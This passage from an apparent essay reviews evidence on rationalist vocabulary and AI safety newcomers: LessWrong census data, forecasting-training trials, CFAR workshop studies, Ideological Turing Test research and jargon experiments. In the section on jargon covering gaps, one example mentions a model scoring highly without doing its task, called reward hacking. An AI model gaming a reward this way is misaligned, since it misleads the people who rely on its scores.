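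They could have reached these views by reasoning well, by trusting Yudkowsky, or before they found the forum. The many-worlds interpretation offers a small clue, because people who know more physics ought to be better at judging the arguments for it. In 2012, respondents who said they could solve the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, gave many worlds a 54% chance on average. Those who couldn't gave it 51%, a difference that could easily be chance. However, people who had been in the community longer were again more likely to believe it. Belief in many worlds seems to have had more to do with LessWrong than with technical knowledge, though people who can solve the equation aren't necessarily experts on how to interpret it.

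In early 2014, Alexander compared newcomers with experienced members and found a more flattering pattern in their views on cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Newcomers thought cryonics had about a 21% chance of working, but hardly any had signed up. Experienced members were more sceptical, yet more of them had signed up. Alexander thought the experienced members had learned to take ideas seriously. Someone can doubt that cryonics will work and still decide that a small chance of a very long life is worth the price.

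A commenter pointed out that the averages had mixed two kinds of experienced member. Those who hadn't signed up for cryonics gave it about a 12% chance of working, and those who had signed up gave it about 26%. So the people who signed up were less sceptical than the newcomers, and no group was both more sceptical and more willing to act. Very few people sign up for cryonics, so any such comparison is unreliable. In the 2012 survey, Alexander had found no link between time in the community and belief in cryonics.

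### How selection can mislead

The organiser wrote that CFAR seemed to make people more comfortable with its techniques. A commenter asked whether it had simply attracted people who were already comfortable with them. The organiser agreed and added a warning about selection effects.

Selection could easily produce a large gap between readers and non-readers even if the essays taught nothing. Suppose that of 100 newcomers, 50 are careful thinkers with an average Brier score of 0.18 and 50 are careless ones with an average of 0.24. If 40 of the careful people and 20 of the careless ones finish the essays, readers will average 0.20 and everyone else 0.225. That gap of 0.025 is more than ten times the one in the census.

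If finishing the Sequences takes patience and an interest in reasoning, readers should have forecast better than non-readers even if the Sequences taught them nothing. Their forecasts were hardly better, which is a little discouraging for defenders of the Sequences. But non-readers who fill in a long LessWrong survey are unusual too. Some may have come to the forum because they already enjoyed forecasting, which could have made the comparison group unusually good at it.

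Like the forum's own debates, the census misses people who gave up on the essays and left, as well as capable engineers who never joined. Asked in the 2024 census for the worst thing about LessWrong, some respondents mentioned insularity and the difficulty of getting started. These respondents had stayed, so their complaints don't show how many others had left.

### What a better survey would ask

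Screwtape wants objective questions that different rationality groups could all ask their members, and has proposed tests of calibration, the conjunction fallacy and consistent values. Another idea is to count how many uses people can think of for the objects in a room. The most interesting proposal tests deference by asking whether people agree with Scott Alexander that one drug carries less risk of Parkinson's disease than another, a claim he has since admitted was a mistake. A similar question about one of Yudkowsky's errors would help show whether reading the Sequences makes people quicker to spot his mistakes or more likely to repeat them.

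To measure calibration, a survey would need perhaps fifty questions on varied subjects, and it should report calibration separately from knowledge. None of the census tests measures open-mindedness well, so the survey could add an Ideological Turing Test, with judges who don't know who wrote each answer. Whoever runs the survey should announce the main comparison before looking at the answers.

The most useful survey would test the same people when they join and again a year later, and ask what they had read in between. The census already lets respondents use a code that links their answers across years. If people who read the Sequences during the year improved more than those who didn't, their starting ability couldn't explain the difference, although their motivation still might.

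A comparison group from outside LessWrong would show whether LessWrong members differ from other people with similar education. Screwtape suggests using groups that overlap with the rationalists but don't set out to teach rationality. One candidate is the readership of Alexander's current blog, Astral Codex Ten. *ACX Survey Results 2025* had 5,975 respondents, about 5,500 of whom agreed to share their answers publicly. Around 44% of the blog's readers don't consider themselves rationalists at all, but they still chose to read a rationalist blogger. For AI safety, a better comparison would be engineers and policy researchers of similar experience who have never used LessWrong.

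The census that opened in December 2025 included some of these improvements, such as more tests of reasoning and questions about whether people had admitted a mistake. It closed in January 2026, and the organiser planned to publish an analysis later that month, but none is easy to find. Even a much better census would need a companion survey of people who started the Sequences and gave up, or who considered joining the field and went elsewhere. That survey could ask what put them off and what they did instead.

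## Trials of teaching calibration and fair treatment of opposing views

Researchers can assign lessons at random to avoid the selection effects that weaken the LessWrong census. Similar numbers of careful thinkers should then end up in the groups that do and don't get a lesson, so a later difference in skill probably comes from the lesson.

Trials show that less than an hour of training can make people better forecasters for most of a year. The evidence that training makes people more open-minded is weaker. None of the trials below compared a lesson that used words like "crux" and "update" with the same lesson in plain English.

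### A 45-minute lesson in forecasting

In 2011 a US intelligence research agency started a forecasting tournament between five university teams. One team, the Good Judgment Project, ran experiments as part of its entry. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first two years. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012. Questions stayed open for a little over three months on average, and volunteers could revise their forecasts throughout.

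In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned forecasters to probability training, scenario training or no training. Each training took about 45 minutes and included questions to check understanding. Probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, to average estimates from several sources, and to watch for overconfidence. To forecast whether a prime minister would resign that year, for example, they would first find out how many leaders in similar trouble had resigned. Scenario training taught people to imagine more ways events could turn out and to check that their probabilities were consistent with each other.

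The tournament used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so the scores given here are halved to match the scale used earlier. In the first year, forecasters without training averaged 0.21 and those with probability training averaged 0.19, an improvement of about 10%. The improvement was 12% in the second year. The researchers then revised the lesson twice, and the improvement in the next two years was 6% and 7%. The first-year gain of 0.02 is twice what overconfidence added to the score of Carla, the hypothetical forecaster who was always 100% sure.

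Unlike the census, the tournament could detect a gain that small, because its forecasters each answered an average of 48 questions in the first year, so luck mattered much less.

These averages include only people who answered more than thirty questions. The lesson may have affected who kept going, so this cutoff may reintroduce a little selection bias. But Mellers and colleagues also found a clear benefit in the first year when they included almost everyone they had assigned.

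Training improved both calibration and resolution, which is how well someone separates events that will happen from those that won't. The evidence for better resolution was very strong, while the gain in calibration was of borderline statistical significance in both years. The gain in resolution is a little surprising, because better resolution usually comes from knowing more, and the lesson in those years taught no politics. Perhaps the lesson helped people look for more useful facts, such as how often similar events had happened.

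Most forecasters were well calibrated even without training, but they did badly when they were certain. Early forecasts of 100% came true only about 70% of the time. The researchers blamed a lack of updating, since people who made up their minds early often didn't return to the question.

### How long the benefit lasted

Mellers and colleagues were impressed that such a short lesson helped over two seasons of eight to ten months each. But forecasters could reread the material whenever they liked, and, according to the course notes *Better forecasting*, they had up to an hour of training every year. The trial is therefore evidence that the benefit lasts most of a year for people who keep forecasting. It doesn't show whether someone who took the lesson once would still forecast better three years later. The same notes say there is limited evidence that teaching people to overcome their biases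 improves their decisions, and call this training "a rare exception".

The volunteers were also unusual in that they all had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed about two hours of tests before they could start. This makes them fairly similar to people entering AI safety, but the questions they answered are less like the ones AI safety asks. A forecaster who is wrong about Berlusconi finds out within months, whereas someone who gives a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 may never get useful feedback.

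Even well-trained forecasters can do badly on a single question. In late 2011 the project asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. Good forecasters started at about 20% and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained people working alone, probably because they had been more confident that there would be no fatal clash.

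### What the lesson added to practice

Everyone in the tournament practised and could see their own Brier score and a list of the best forecasters in their group, so the trial measured what a lesson adds for people who already get practice and feedback. Someone who read the same material but never made a forecast might gain nothing from it.

Practice alone seems to have done little from one year to the next, since untrained forecasters who returned for another season were no more accurate than untrained newcomers. Training may have helped partly by changing how people practised. In the third year, trained forecasters made about 4.3 forecasts per question, compared with 1.9 for untrained ones. But the change in practice can't be the whole explanation, because in the first two years training still helped after the researchers accounted for how often people revised their forecasts.

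The researchers turned the principles of probability training into the acronym CHAMP, later CHAMPS KNOW, in which A stood for "Adjust and update forecasts when appropriate". No group learned the same principles without the acronym, so nobody knows whether the acronym helped. Scenario training used a different acronym, QUEST, and different terms. Mellers and colleagues found it somewhat less effective than probability training, though the two were equally effective among forecasters who answered more than thirty questions. If people can improve with either set of terms, neither set is essential.

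In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principle they had used to explain a forecast. Forecasts labelled as using comparison classes, meaning groups of similar past events, were more accurate than others, those labelled "adjust and update" were no better or worse, and those labelled "other perspectives should inform forecasts" were less accurate. Forecasters chose the labels themselves and may have turned to other perspectives when a question was hard, so the last result doesn't show that listening to other people makes forecasts worse. But the results are a reason not to assume that people who name a good habit have good judgment.

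Working in teams made a bigger difference than the lesson. The researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to teams that shared news and criticised each other's reasoning on a website. The figures below are average Brier scores, again halved, for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of first-year questions.

| | No training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.20 | 0.18 |
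| Working in a team | 0.165 | 0.15 |

Untrained team members did better than trained people working alone. This fits Lave and Wenger's idea that people learn by taking part in shared work, but team members also had more information, which could have improved their scores without any gain in individual skill. The researchers had also taught team members how to explain a forecast and criticise one constructively. Useful disagreement of this kind is much of what rationalists hope to achieve with double crux.

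### CFAR's study of its workshops

CFAR teaches far more than forecasting, and its main study covers many other areas of life. Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* surveyed people about a week before a four-day CFAR workshop and again about a year later. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 completed the second.

Workshop participants reported improvements on 13 of 24 measures, far more than chance would produce. The largest improvement, 0.45 standard deviations, was in how they approached projects, for example by planning for obstacles. A change of that size would move an average participant to about the 67th percentile of the original group. Participants said they found a useful new technique every 98 days before the workshop and every 59 days afterwards. They also felt more conscientious and more satisfied with their work.

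The study is much less informative about the habits that the rationalist vocabulary names. Keys explains that people's "epistemics", roughly how well they form beliefs, were not a focus. Openness to experience, a personality trait that includes intellectual curiosity, didn't change, and neither did the number of people who could remember a friend telling them about something they should improve. The proportion who had recently discussed whether a bias was affecting them rose from 56% to 64%, but that could easily be chance.

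The survey included a calibration test. To stop people from remembering the questions, CFAR gave the test to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards. The groups were therefore small, and those tested before the workshop showed no clear miscalibration for it to correct. The result is not evidence for or against CFAR's teaching.

One reasoning puzzle was hard enough to leave room for improvement. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her. Many people answer that there is no way to tell without knowing whether Anne is married. Before the workshop 34% got it right, and afterwards 43% did, but with so few people the difference could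 be luck. In the 2012 census, 46% of LessWrong users got it right.

Most of the other measures were self-reported. Keys points out that the workshops teach participants that planning for obstacles is good, so they may afterwards be more likely to say they do it. This is a serious problem for any study of rationalist training, because someone who has learned that good reasoners update often will probably report updating often.

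CFAR's larger study had no comparison group either. CFAR had randomised admissions in a small 2012 trial, but this meant finding people who wanted to attend and then making them wait a year. It left that trial unpublished for years because it thought the sample was too small to be informative, and later called the delay a mistake. For the larger study, it preferred to survey more people rather than randomise again. A decade later, a commenter on *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* was still pointing out the lack of a control group.

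Keys tried to rule out other explanations. Conscientiousness normally rises by about 0.03 standard deviations a year in people's twenties, but participants' scores rose by 0.24. For the last two workshops, extra reminders raised the response rate to 88%, and participants in those workshops improved by the same average amount as the whole sample. These checks make it less likely that ageing or missing responses explain the results, but they can't rule out that people book a self-improvement workshop when they are already about to change their lives.

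The workshops may well have helped people get more done, but if so, the cause could have been a new friend or a few days away from work rather than the vocabulary.

### How well people can already state an opponent's view

Questionnaires are particularly unreliable for open-mindedness, because few people want to call themselves closed-minded. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, turned Caplan's idea into a test that doesn't rely on self-description. They asked 600 people in Britain, split between the two sides on Brexit, Covid vaccines and veganism, to give three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated the reasons without knowing who had written them. An imitation passed if people who held the view agreed with it at least as much as with a typical argument from their own side.

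About 54% of the imitations passed on vaccines, 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism. Some genuine arguments would also have failed, since the pass mark was close to their average score. The writers had no training for the task, and those who often read about the topic or discussed it with opponents were no more likely to pass.

*Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, a study of 1,648 people, found much the same in the United States. Members of each party were randomly assigned to write short statements as a Democrat or as a Republican, and each party imitated the other convincingly. In a 1972 study described on Econlib, however, supporters and opponents of the Vietnam War tried to write statements that the other side would endorse, and the other side rejected more of these than of its own members' statements. The studies used different tasks and standards, so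 they don't show that people have got better at imitating their opponents.

People can also state an opponent's view accurately without treating it fairly. Brand and colleagues had to remove insults from many of the imitations before anyone rated them. One writer had described vaccine opponents as idiots who thought they would become magnetic. People who passed the test tended to have a better opinion of their opponents, but in the Brexit group the difference was tiny. About 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed.

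These results make it hard to argue that people need a special word before they can describe an opposing view. They do not show whether training would help with a harder task, such as setting out a whole argument about AI risk and answering questions on it.

### Practice at arguing the other side

In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025), Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck tested whether arguing for the other side changes people. They asked 203 students about divisive policies such as abortion laws, then randomly assigned each to defend their own side or the opposite one. Some spent 25 minutes preparing and then debated another student in an anonymous chat, while others only wrote down their arguments. Other students judged who had argued best and who was pretending. Winners, who had to make the better argument and seem sincere, earned more money or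 course credit.

Students who argued in writing for the side opposite their own felt 0.45 standard deviations warmer towards people who disagreed with them, but the researchers could no longer detect this change two to six weeks later. Students who argued for the opposite side in a debate felt 0.37 standard deviations warmer, and this change was still present at the follow-up.

These results don't show that debate has longer-lasting effects than writing, because the researchers didn't randomly assign students to debate or write. They ran all the debates first and the writing sessions later. Only 52 students took part in the writing sessions, so the study could easily have missed a lasting effect. The better comparison is between writers whose side was assigned at random. Among them, students who argued the opposite side changed more than those who argued their own.

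Students also moved towards the position they had to defend, by 0.91 standard deviations after writing and 0.51 after debating, and some of this movement lasted. The sides were assigned at random, so the assignment itself gave students no evidence about abortion law. A defender of steelmanning might still welcome the movement as evidence that people can change their minds. Some students may have discovered good arguments they hadn't considered, while others may have talked themselves into a view. A test of open-mindedness should check whether people move further when the arguments are stronger, because someone who adopts whatever view they last defended isn't reasoning well.

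Students whom the judges rated as more convincing or sincere didn't change more than the rest. If that holds up, preparing matters more than performing well, and a newcomer could benefit from an honest but clumsy attempt to argue the other side's case.

*Perspective taking through model building* (2026), a larger study, tested repeated practice. At the start and end of an introductory course, 1,479 students at two American universities answered questions about open-mindedness. During the course, 636 of them completed three assignments in which they mapped what each side of a controversy believed about causes and effects, which resembles looking for cruxes. Students who didn't do the assignments rated themselves less open-minded and less intellectually humble by the end of the term, while the ratings of those who did them held steady. Preventing a decline is useful, but students who had just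 done three assignments on opposing views could probably guess which answers would look good.

Reading opponents' reasons may also help. Stanley, Whitehead and colleagues, in *Exposure to Opposing Reasons Reduces Negative Impressions of Ideological Opponents*, found that people expect opponents to have worse reasons than allies do, and that they think better of opponents after seeing their reasons. According to *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, reading both sides of an argument can make people more extreme, but this is infrequent.

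### Words, explanations and practice

A lesson in rationalist reasoning can give people a word for a habit, an explanation of that habit, and practice with feedback. Researchers can find out which of these helps only by changing one and keeping the others the same. The table lists what differed between the groups in each study.

| | What differed between groups | What everyone got |
|---|---|---|
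| Good Judgment Project | An explanation, together with its own acronyms | Months of forecasting, with scores |
| CFAR workshops | Nothing, as there was only one group | Words, explanations, practice and new acquaintances |
| Gamba and colleagues | Which side students practised arguing | The same instructions and incentives |
| *Perspective taking through model building* | Three assignments on opposing views | An introductory university course |

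None of these trials tested the effect of the vocabulary separately. The tournament provides good evidence that an explanation helps people who are already practising. Gamba and colleagues provide some evidence that practising making the other side's case changes how people feel about their opponents, whether or not the exercise is called steelmanning.

Researchers could test the vocabulary directly with a simple trial that randomly assigns newcomers to three groups. Two groups would take lessons with the same examples and exercises, but one lesson would use "update", "crux" and "steelman" and the other would use plain phrases. The third group would get only a list of definitions. Everyone would then make forecasts and restate opposing arguments for judges who didn't know which group they were in.

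The difficulty is that the words may have only a small effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about this many people in each:

$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

In the tournament's first two years, training improved scores by roughly half a standard deviation, an effect that takes about 63 people per group to detect. If the special words contributed a fifth of that, or 0.1 standard deviations, the trial would need almost 1,600 people per group to detect their effect. No single AI safety course is likely to recruit that many people, but several courses could pool their results.

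Nobody has randomly assigned people to read the Sequences, so the evidence supports short, practical teaching more than any particular text. The tournament lesson took about a ninetieth of the time it takes to read all of Yudkowsky's original posts. The essays might still teach things that a forecasting score doesn't measure, such as when to distrust a clever argument. But an organisation that wants better-calibrated staff can start with an hour on base rates and a few months of scored forecasts, neither of which requires having read the Sequences.

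## Experiments on readers who meet unfamiliar jargon

In experiments on jargon, people read the same content in different words, so these experiments can show what difference the wording makes. The teaching trials couldn't, because they compared whole lessons. Most of the jargon experiments measure processing fluency, which is how easy a text feels to read and understand.

Jargon usually makes a text feel harder, and in one large experiment it also left readers less interested in the subject. But jargon can also make a bad explanation seem better. None of the experiments below used words like "crux" or "update", and most participants were members of the public with no particular reason to care about what they were reading.

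### One experiment, two papers

For *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (2019), Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues recruited 650 American adults online to read three short paragraphs, on self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting. The researchers randomly gave about half of them versions with ten specialised terms per paragraph, and gave the rest versions with plain substitutes. In an example from Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (2020), a surgical robot worked through "motion scaling and tremor reduction" in the jargon version, while in the plain version programming made its movements "more precise and less shaky".

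On a seven-point scale, readers of the jargon version rated the text 4.57 for ease and readers of the plain version rated it 5.27. That gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, so the average reader of the jargon version found the text harder than about three-quarters of the other group did. But the jargon was dense, with more special terms in each three-sentence paragraph than the five that the LessWrong user used in the same space in the invented exchange about releasing a model.

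Bullock and colleagues also asked how much people resisted the text, for instance by thinking of counterarguments, and whether they supported the technologies. They then estimated a chain of effects. Plain wording made the text feel 0.70 points easier, each point of ease went with 0.31 points less resistance, and each point less resistance went with 0.39 points more support:

$$0.70 \times 0.31 \times 0.39 \approx 0.08$$

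Replacing thirty terms raised support by less than a tenth of a point through this route. Bullock and colleagues call the effect large, but they are describing how well the whole model predicts support, including people's own ratings of ease and resistance. They controlled only the wording, and they acknowledge that they can't be sure the later links in the chain are causal. For example, someone who already disliked self-driving cars might have argued with the text and found it unpleasant to read for that reason.

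A second paper, Shulman, Dixon and colleagues' *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (2020), reports other answers from the same 650 people. Those who read the jargon identified less with the science community and were more inclined to say that they weren't good at science or weren't qualified to discuss it. Identifying less with the science community was in turn associated with less interest in science and a weaker sense of understanding it.

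This result is the most worrying for anyone who wants more people to join a technical field, because the jargon changed how readers saw both the text and themselves. But the two papers report the same experiment, so the second doesn't confirm the first. The researchers also questioned readers right after they read the text, and the feeling may have faded later that day.

Independent research supports the basic finding about reading ease. Dayton and Dragojevic (2024), in *Effects of Jargon and Source Accent on Receptivity to Science Communication*, played Americans a recording of someone describing science. Jargon made the speaker harder to follow, especially when the speaker had a foreign accent. In an international field, using the same word may therefore disadvantage some people more than others.

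### Definitions that readers didn't open

In the 650-person experiment, about half of the participants could hold the mouse over an underlined term to see a definition, which used the wording from the plain version. They found the text no easier than the other participants did. Hillary Shulman, who worked on both papers, concluded that readers take difficult words as a sign that they don't belong, and that explaining the words doesn't undo this.

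However, Shulman told an interviewer for Social Science Space's *Jargon May Be Even Worse for Communicating Complexity Than You Thought* (2020) that participants had chosen not to look at the definitions. So the experiment tested the effect of offering definitions that participants didn't read. She thinks misunderstanding can't have been the main problem, because confused readers would have looked the words up. But they may have been confused and not cared. They were being paid to finish a twenty-minute survey, and nothing depended on whether they understood bioprinting. A newcomer who has to answer a colleague's message has more reason to look words up.

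The experiment did not test sentences that use a term and define it immediately, although the article introduces the finding as a sign that this may not help. Readers saw either the term, with or without a hidden definition, or the plain words alone. The plain words made the text easier when readers could see them without doing anything.

Support for the technologies also differed by 0.22 points between the groups with and without definitions, which is more than the 0.08 from the chain above. This difference is hard to interpret because about half of each group read the plain version, which had no jargon to look up.

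### When jargon does less harm

People may put up with difficult words if they badly want the information. In March and April 2020, Shulman and Bullock (2020), in *Don't dumb it down*, asked 393 Americans to read about COVID-19, flood risk or federal emergency policy, again with or without jargon. Jargon made the policy text feel 0.74 points harder and the flood text 0.47 points harder, but it made no detectable difference to how hard the COVID-19 text felt.

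Shulman and Bullock think people in the first weeks of lockdown were motivated enough to work through the hard words, but they acknowledge that the news may already have taught people the words about the virus. If motivation is the explanation, keen newcomers to AI safety will cope with the jargon from the start, while those who are only curious will struggle. If it is familiarity, everyone who stays for a few weeks will stop noticing the jargon.

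In the same experiment, people who had read the jargon rated the message 0.35 points more credible once the researchers accounted for how easy they found the text. For emergency policy, the extra difficulty lowered credibility by 0.22 points, leaving a net gain of 0.13. The same calculation gives a net gain of 0.19 for floods. Gains this small could be due to chance, but they don't fit the idea that jargon simply makes people distrust what they read.

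Words about method may also bother readers less than words about a subject. In 2024, researchers gave 209 people a news story about a lung cancer drug, with or without terms such as "causality" and "random assignment". Both groups found it about equally easy. A sample that size would almost certainly have revealed a gap as large as the one in the 650-person experiment, but would probably have missed one a third as large. Liberals found the version with jargon harder and conservatives didn't, but it would take a larger experiment to show whether that difference is real.

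The terms in this experiment are the closest to the rationalist vocabulary, much of which is also about how to reason. But most people have come across "causality" before, often at school, where few have heard "steelman".

One objection to plain language is that it makes hard subjects look easy. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which non-experts read arguments about medical issues that were either full of technical terms or had those terms translated. People who read the translated versions understood the argument and assumed that this qualified them to judge it. They agreed more with the claims, felt surer of their own judgment and were less interested in consulting an expert.

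Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, looked for the same problem among 1,192 people and found that readers of plainer texts didn't become overconfident. These readers also rated the writer higher for integrity and goodwill. The two experiments used different texts, so plain language may still cause overconfidence in some cases, but the risk looks smaller than before. This weakens the argument that difficult words in AI safety usefully remind beginners how much they have to learn.

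### The first email at a new job

Only one of these experiments put people in a position similar to a newcomer's. In *Jargon in the Workplace Reduces Processing Fluency, Self-Efficacy, and Information Seeking*, Bullock and Bisbey (2025) asked more than 1,800 people to imagine starting a new job. Half received an email with terms such as "intranet" and "EFT" (for electronic payments), and the other half received a plain one, according to Safety+Health's *Too much jargon could hinder worker morale, study shows*. People who received the email with jargon found it harder, felt less secure and were less likely to say they would ask for help.

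The University of Florida's *Workplace jargon hurts employee morale, collaboration, study finds* reports that older people had more trouble with the jargon but were more willing than younger people to ask what it meant. Younger people were also less willing to pass information on.

If that holds in real offices, it undermines the usual defence of special terms, that anyone who doesn't know one can ask, because the people who most need to ask may be the least likely to. But the participants were only imagining a job. Someone who can't do their real work without knowing what a word means will probably ask in the end, even if they feel foolish.

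### How jargon covers a gap in an explanation

The studies described so far mostly found that jargon burdens readers, but psychologists who study explanations have often found that people like explanations better when they contain jargon. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, tried to reconcile the two findings in nine experiments with 6,698 people.

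They began with circular explanations, which only restate what they are supposed to explain. One question was why scented candles cause bladder cancer, and the circular answer was that burning them changes how bladder cells replicate, which leads to cancer. A second version added that the change was to "base excision repair", and a third used that phrase in place of some of the plain words. Other participants read partial explanations, or complete ones that described each step. Everyone rated how satisfying and comprehensible the explanations were, from 1 to 7. The table shows how jargon changed the ratings.

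| Explanation | Satisfying, jargon added | Satisfying, jargon substituted | Comprehensible, jargon added | Comprehensible, jargon substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Partial | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Changes of 0.10 or less are too small to distinguish from zero. Jargon therefore made explanations more satisfying only when they were circular, and it never made them easier to understand. People still rated circular explanations with jargon well below complete ones.

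Cruz and Lombrozo suspected that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the unfamiliar term fills it. In the next experiment, they asked people how many gaps each explanation had. Adding jargon to a circular explanation made people see fewer gaps, and this accounted for part of the rise in satisfaction. Jargon also made the writer seem more expert, but apparent expertise alone can't explain the pattern, because it rose for complete explanations too, and satisfaction with those didn't.

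The readers weren't learning anything from the terms. When Cruz and Lombrozo replaced real words with invented ones, such as "dryholysis" for "hydrolysis", the invented words still made circular explanations more satisfying. The same thing happened when the explanations appeared in made-up social media posts.

There are many opportunities to make this mistake in AI safety. Suppose a newcomer asks why a model got a high score without doing the task, and a colleague answers that it was reward hacking. That term only names what the newcomer just described. Learning that the problem is common enough to have a name may be useful, but the newcomer still doesn't know what went wrong in this case and may no longer feel the need to ask. The same can happen when someone gives "inferential distance" as the reason a person rejected an argument.

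Learning a term's definition may not stop people from being swayed by circular explanations that use it. Aslanov and Guerra (2023), in *Tautological formal explanations*, found that people in Russia and Chile preferred circular explanations with a label to those without one. People who could identify the label's correct definition were not clearly harder to satisfy, though the study was too small to rule out a modest difference.

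Making readers use the explanation works better. Cruz and Lombrozo asked some people a follow-up question that only the complete explanation could answer. For circular explanations, the advantage from jargon fell from about 0.95 points to 0.55. When they asked people to explain the phenomenon in their own words, it fell from about 1.1 to 0.5. Roughly half of the illusion remained, but both remedies are easy to apply, and the second is close to Yudkowsky's exercise of banning a word.

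Only 22% of the usable explanations that people wrote after reading jargon still contained any. Another 421 people rated the explanations, and scored those that kept the jargon 0.92 points higher than those written after reading a plain version. Explanations that dropped the jargon scored no higher than the plain ones. This suggests that people who repeat a term impress others whether or not they understand it.

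Before writing, people who later dropped the jargon couldn't predict how well others would rate their explanations. The correlation between their predictions and the ratings was 0.06, and it rose to 0.16 after they had written them. Cruz and Lombrozo call this improved calibration, using the term more loosely than forecasters do. The result came from an exploratory analysis, and their original prediction, that jargon would make people overrate their explanations, was wrong. On average, people underrated their explanations whether or not they had read jargon first.

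*Scientific jargon can be 'satisfying' — but misleading* (Rogers and Shulman, 2025), a commentary on these experiments, describes a dilemma between technical language, which conveys precision and authority, and simpler language, which is clearer. The results suggest that there isn't much of a dilemma for someone who has a complete explanation to give, because jargon made complete explanations harder to follow and no more satisfying.

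### Who uses the most jargon

If repeating a term impresses people, those with the most to prove should do it more. Zachariah Brown, Eric Anicich and Adam Galinsky tested this in nine studies published in 2020. *People use jargon to make up for their low standing* (Warren, 2020) describes one in which business students chose between two descriptions of a start-up for a competition, one full of jargon and one in plain English. The jargon was the choice of 41% of students who thought they were competing against graduates who had founded companies, which gave the students low status by comparison, and 29% of those who thought they were competing against undergraduates.

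In another study, people played an academic answering questions about their research in a live chat, with notes that paired every technical term with its plain meaning. Some imagined working at a small college that others in their field looked down on, and they used more of the technical terms than those who imagined being respected researchers at an Ivy League university. When the researchers asked another group about their reasons, people in the low-status role were more concerned with how the audience would judge them, which helped explain their choice of words.

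Columbia Business School reports that the team also looked outside the laboratory, examining the titles of 64,000 dissertations and theses, and found more jargon in those from lower-ranked universities. *Local and Global Status Insecurities Independently Predict Compensatory Jargon Use* (Galinsky, Brown and Anicich, 2024), a later study of conference posters, found that an author's university and their rank among their co-authors each independently predicted jargon use. Universities differ in many ways besides prestige, so the experiments are better evidence that status itself affects jargon use.

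Newcomers nearly always have low status, so these results complicate the idea that fluent use of "crux" and "update" identifies an insider. If the percentages for the business students also held for equal numbers of new and established staff at an AI safety organisation, 41 of every 70 people who chose the jargon would be new. Using it would then be slight evidence that the speaker had recently arrived. This should apply mainly to people who have been there a few months, since the students were shown the jargon, whereas someone in their first week may not know any.

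The effect was limited, as most students in both groups chose plain English. It may also be easy to reduce, because people in this research used less jargon when someone stressed that being understood was important.

It is less clear whether jargon raises a speaker's standing, which Warren calls the big unanswered question. Cruz and Lombrozo's raters were impressed by the explanations they read, but they knew nothing about the writers. Brown told Columbia that, in other research by the team, audiences were more likely to dismiss the same words as jargon when they came from someone of low status. People may therefore accept "crux" as useful shorthand from a senior researcher but hear it as imitation from a newcomer.

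### Engineers, and words that look familiar

An engineer considering a career in AI safety differs a lot from someone paid a few dollars to read about surgical robots. She has already learned hundreds of technical terms, so one more strange word is unlikely to convince her that she's bad at science. She might instead conclude that the people using it are odd, a reaction these experiments didn't measure. Cruz and Lombrozo expect better-informed or more sceptical readers to be slower to assume that jargon must mean something.

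A newcomer's motivation will depend on her situation. In the first week of a job in AI safety, she has as much reason to persist as people reading about COVID-19 in 2020. If she already has a good job elsewhere and is reading a forum post out of curiosity, she is more like the people who read about federal emergency policy. None of the experiments followed readers long enough to see whether they lost interest in a field and left, so the results show how jargon might begin to screen people out, but not that it does.

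Some rationalist terms also differ from the jargon in the 650-person experiment because they look like ordinary words. Readers can see at once that they don't know "laparoscopy", one of the experiment's terms, and the same is true of "steelman" and perhaps "epistemic status". But "update" is an ordinary word, and a newcomer who reads "I updated on the test results" may think it means "I looked at the latest results". The sentence feels easy, so the newcomer won't feel excluded or look up a definition.

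People make jargon out of familiar words, and it can help those who were present when it was coined. In an experiment reported in *Jargonization, Language Development, and Team Performance* (Reagans, Burt and Liu, 2026), 93 teams of five had to work out which abstract shape all five members had in common by messaging each other. In the first round they typically needed 104 messages and almost nine minutes. Teams that reached the fifteenth round needed about 35 messages and just over a minute, and by then whole messages consisted of labels such as "priest, swimmer, kneeler, bunny, sitter". Only about a fifth of the teams, the quicker ones, got that far, so the comparison may exaggerate the improvement. Teams that relied more on this shorthand developed a common language faster, and that language improved their accuracy more.

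Nobody joined those teams halfway through. A new member would have known every word in the message but not which shape was the priest, and would have realised they were missing something. Someone who takes "update" to mean "look at the latest results" has no sign that they have misunderstood.

Most of these experiments asked readers how easy a text felt, which would miss this kind of failure. Bullock and colleagues note that they didn't measure comprehension directly. A better test for the rationalist vocabulary would be to show engineers a sentence such as "I'm against release, and my crux is the failed security test", and ask whether the speaker would change their mind if the test result turned out to be wrong. Engineers who know the special meaning of "crux" should say yes, while those who think it means "main point" would have to guess, and might still be sure they had understood.

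## How newcomers' language changes in online communities

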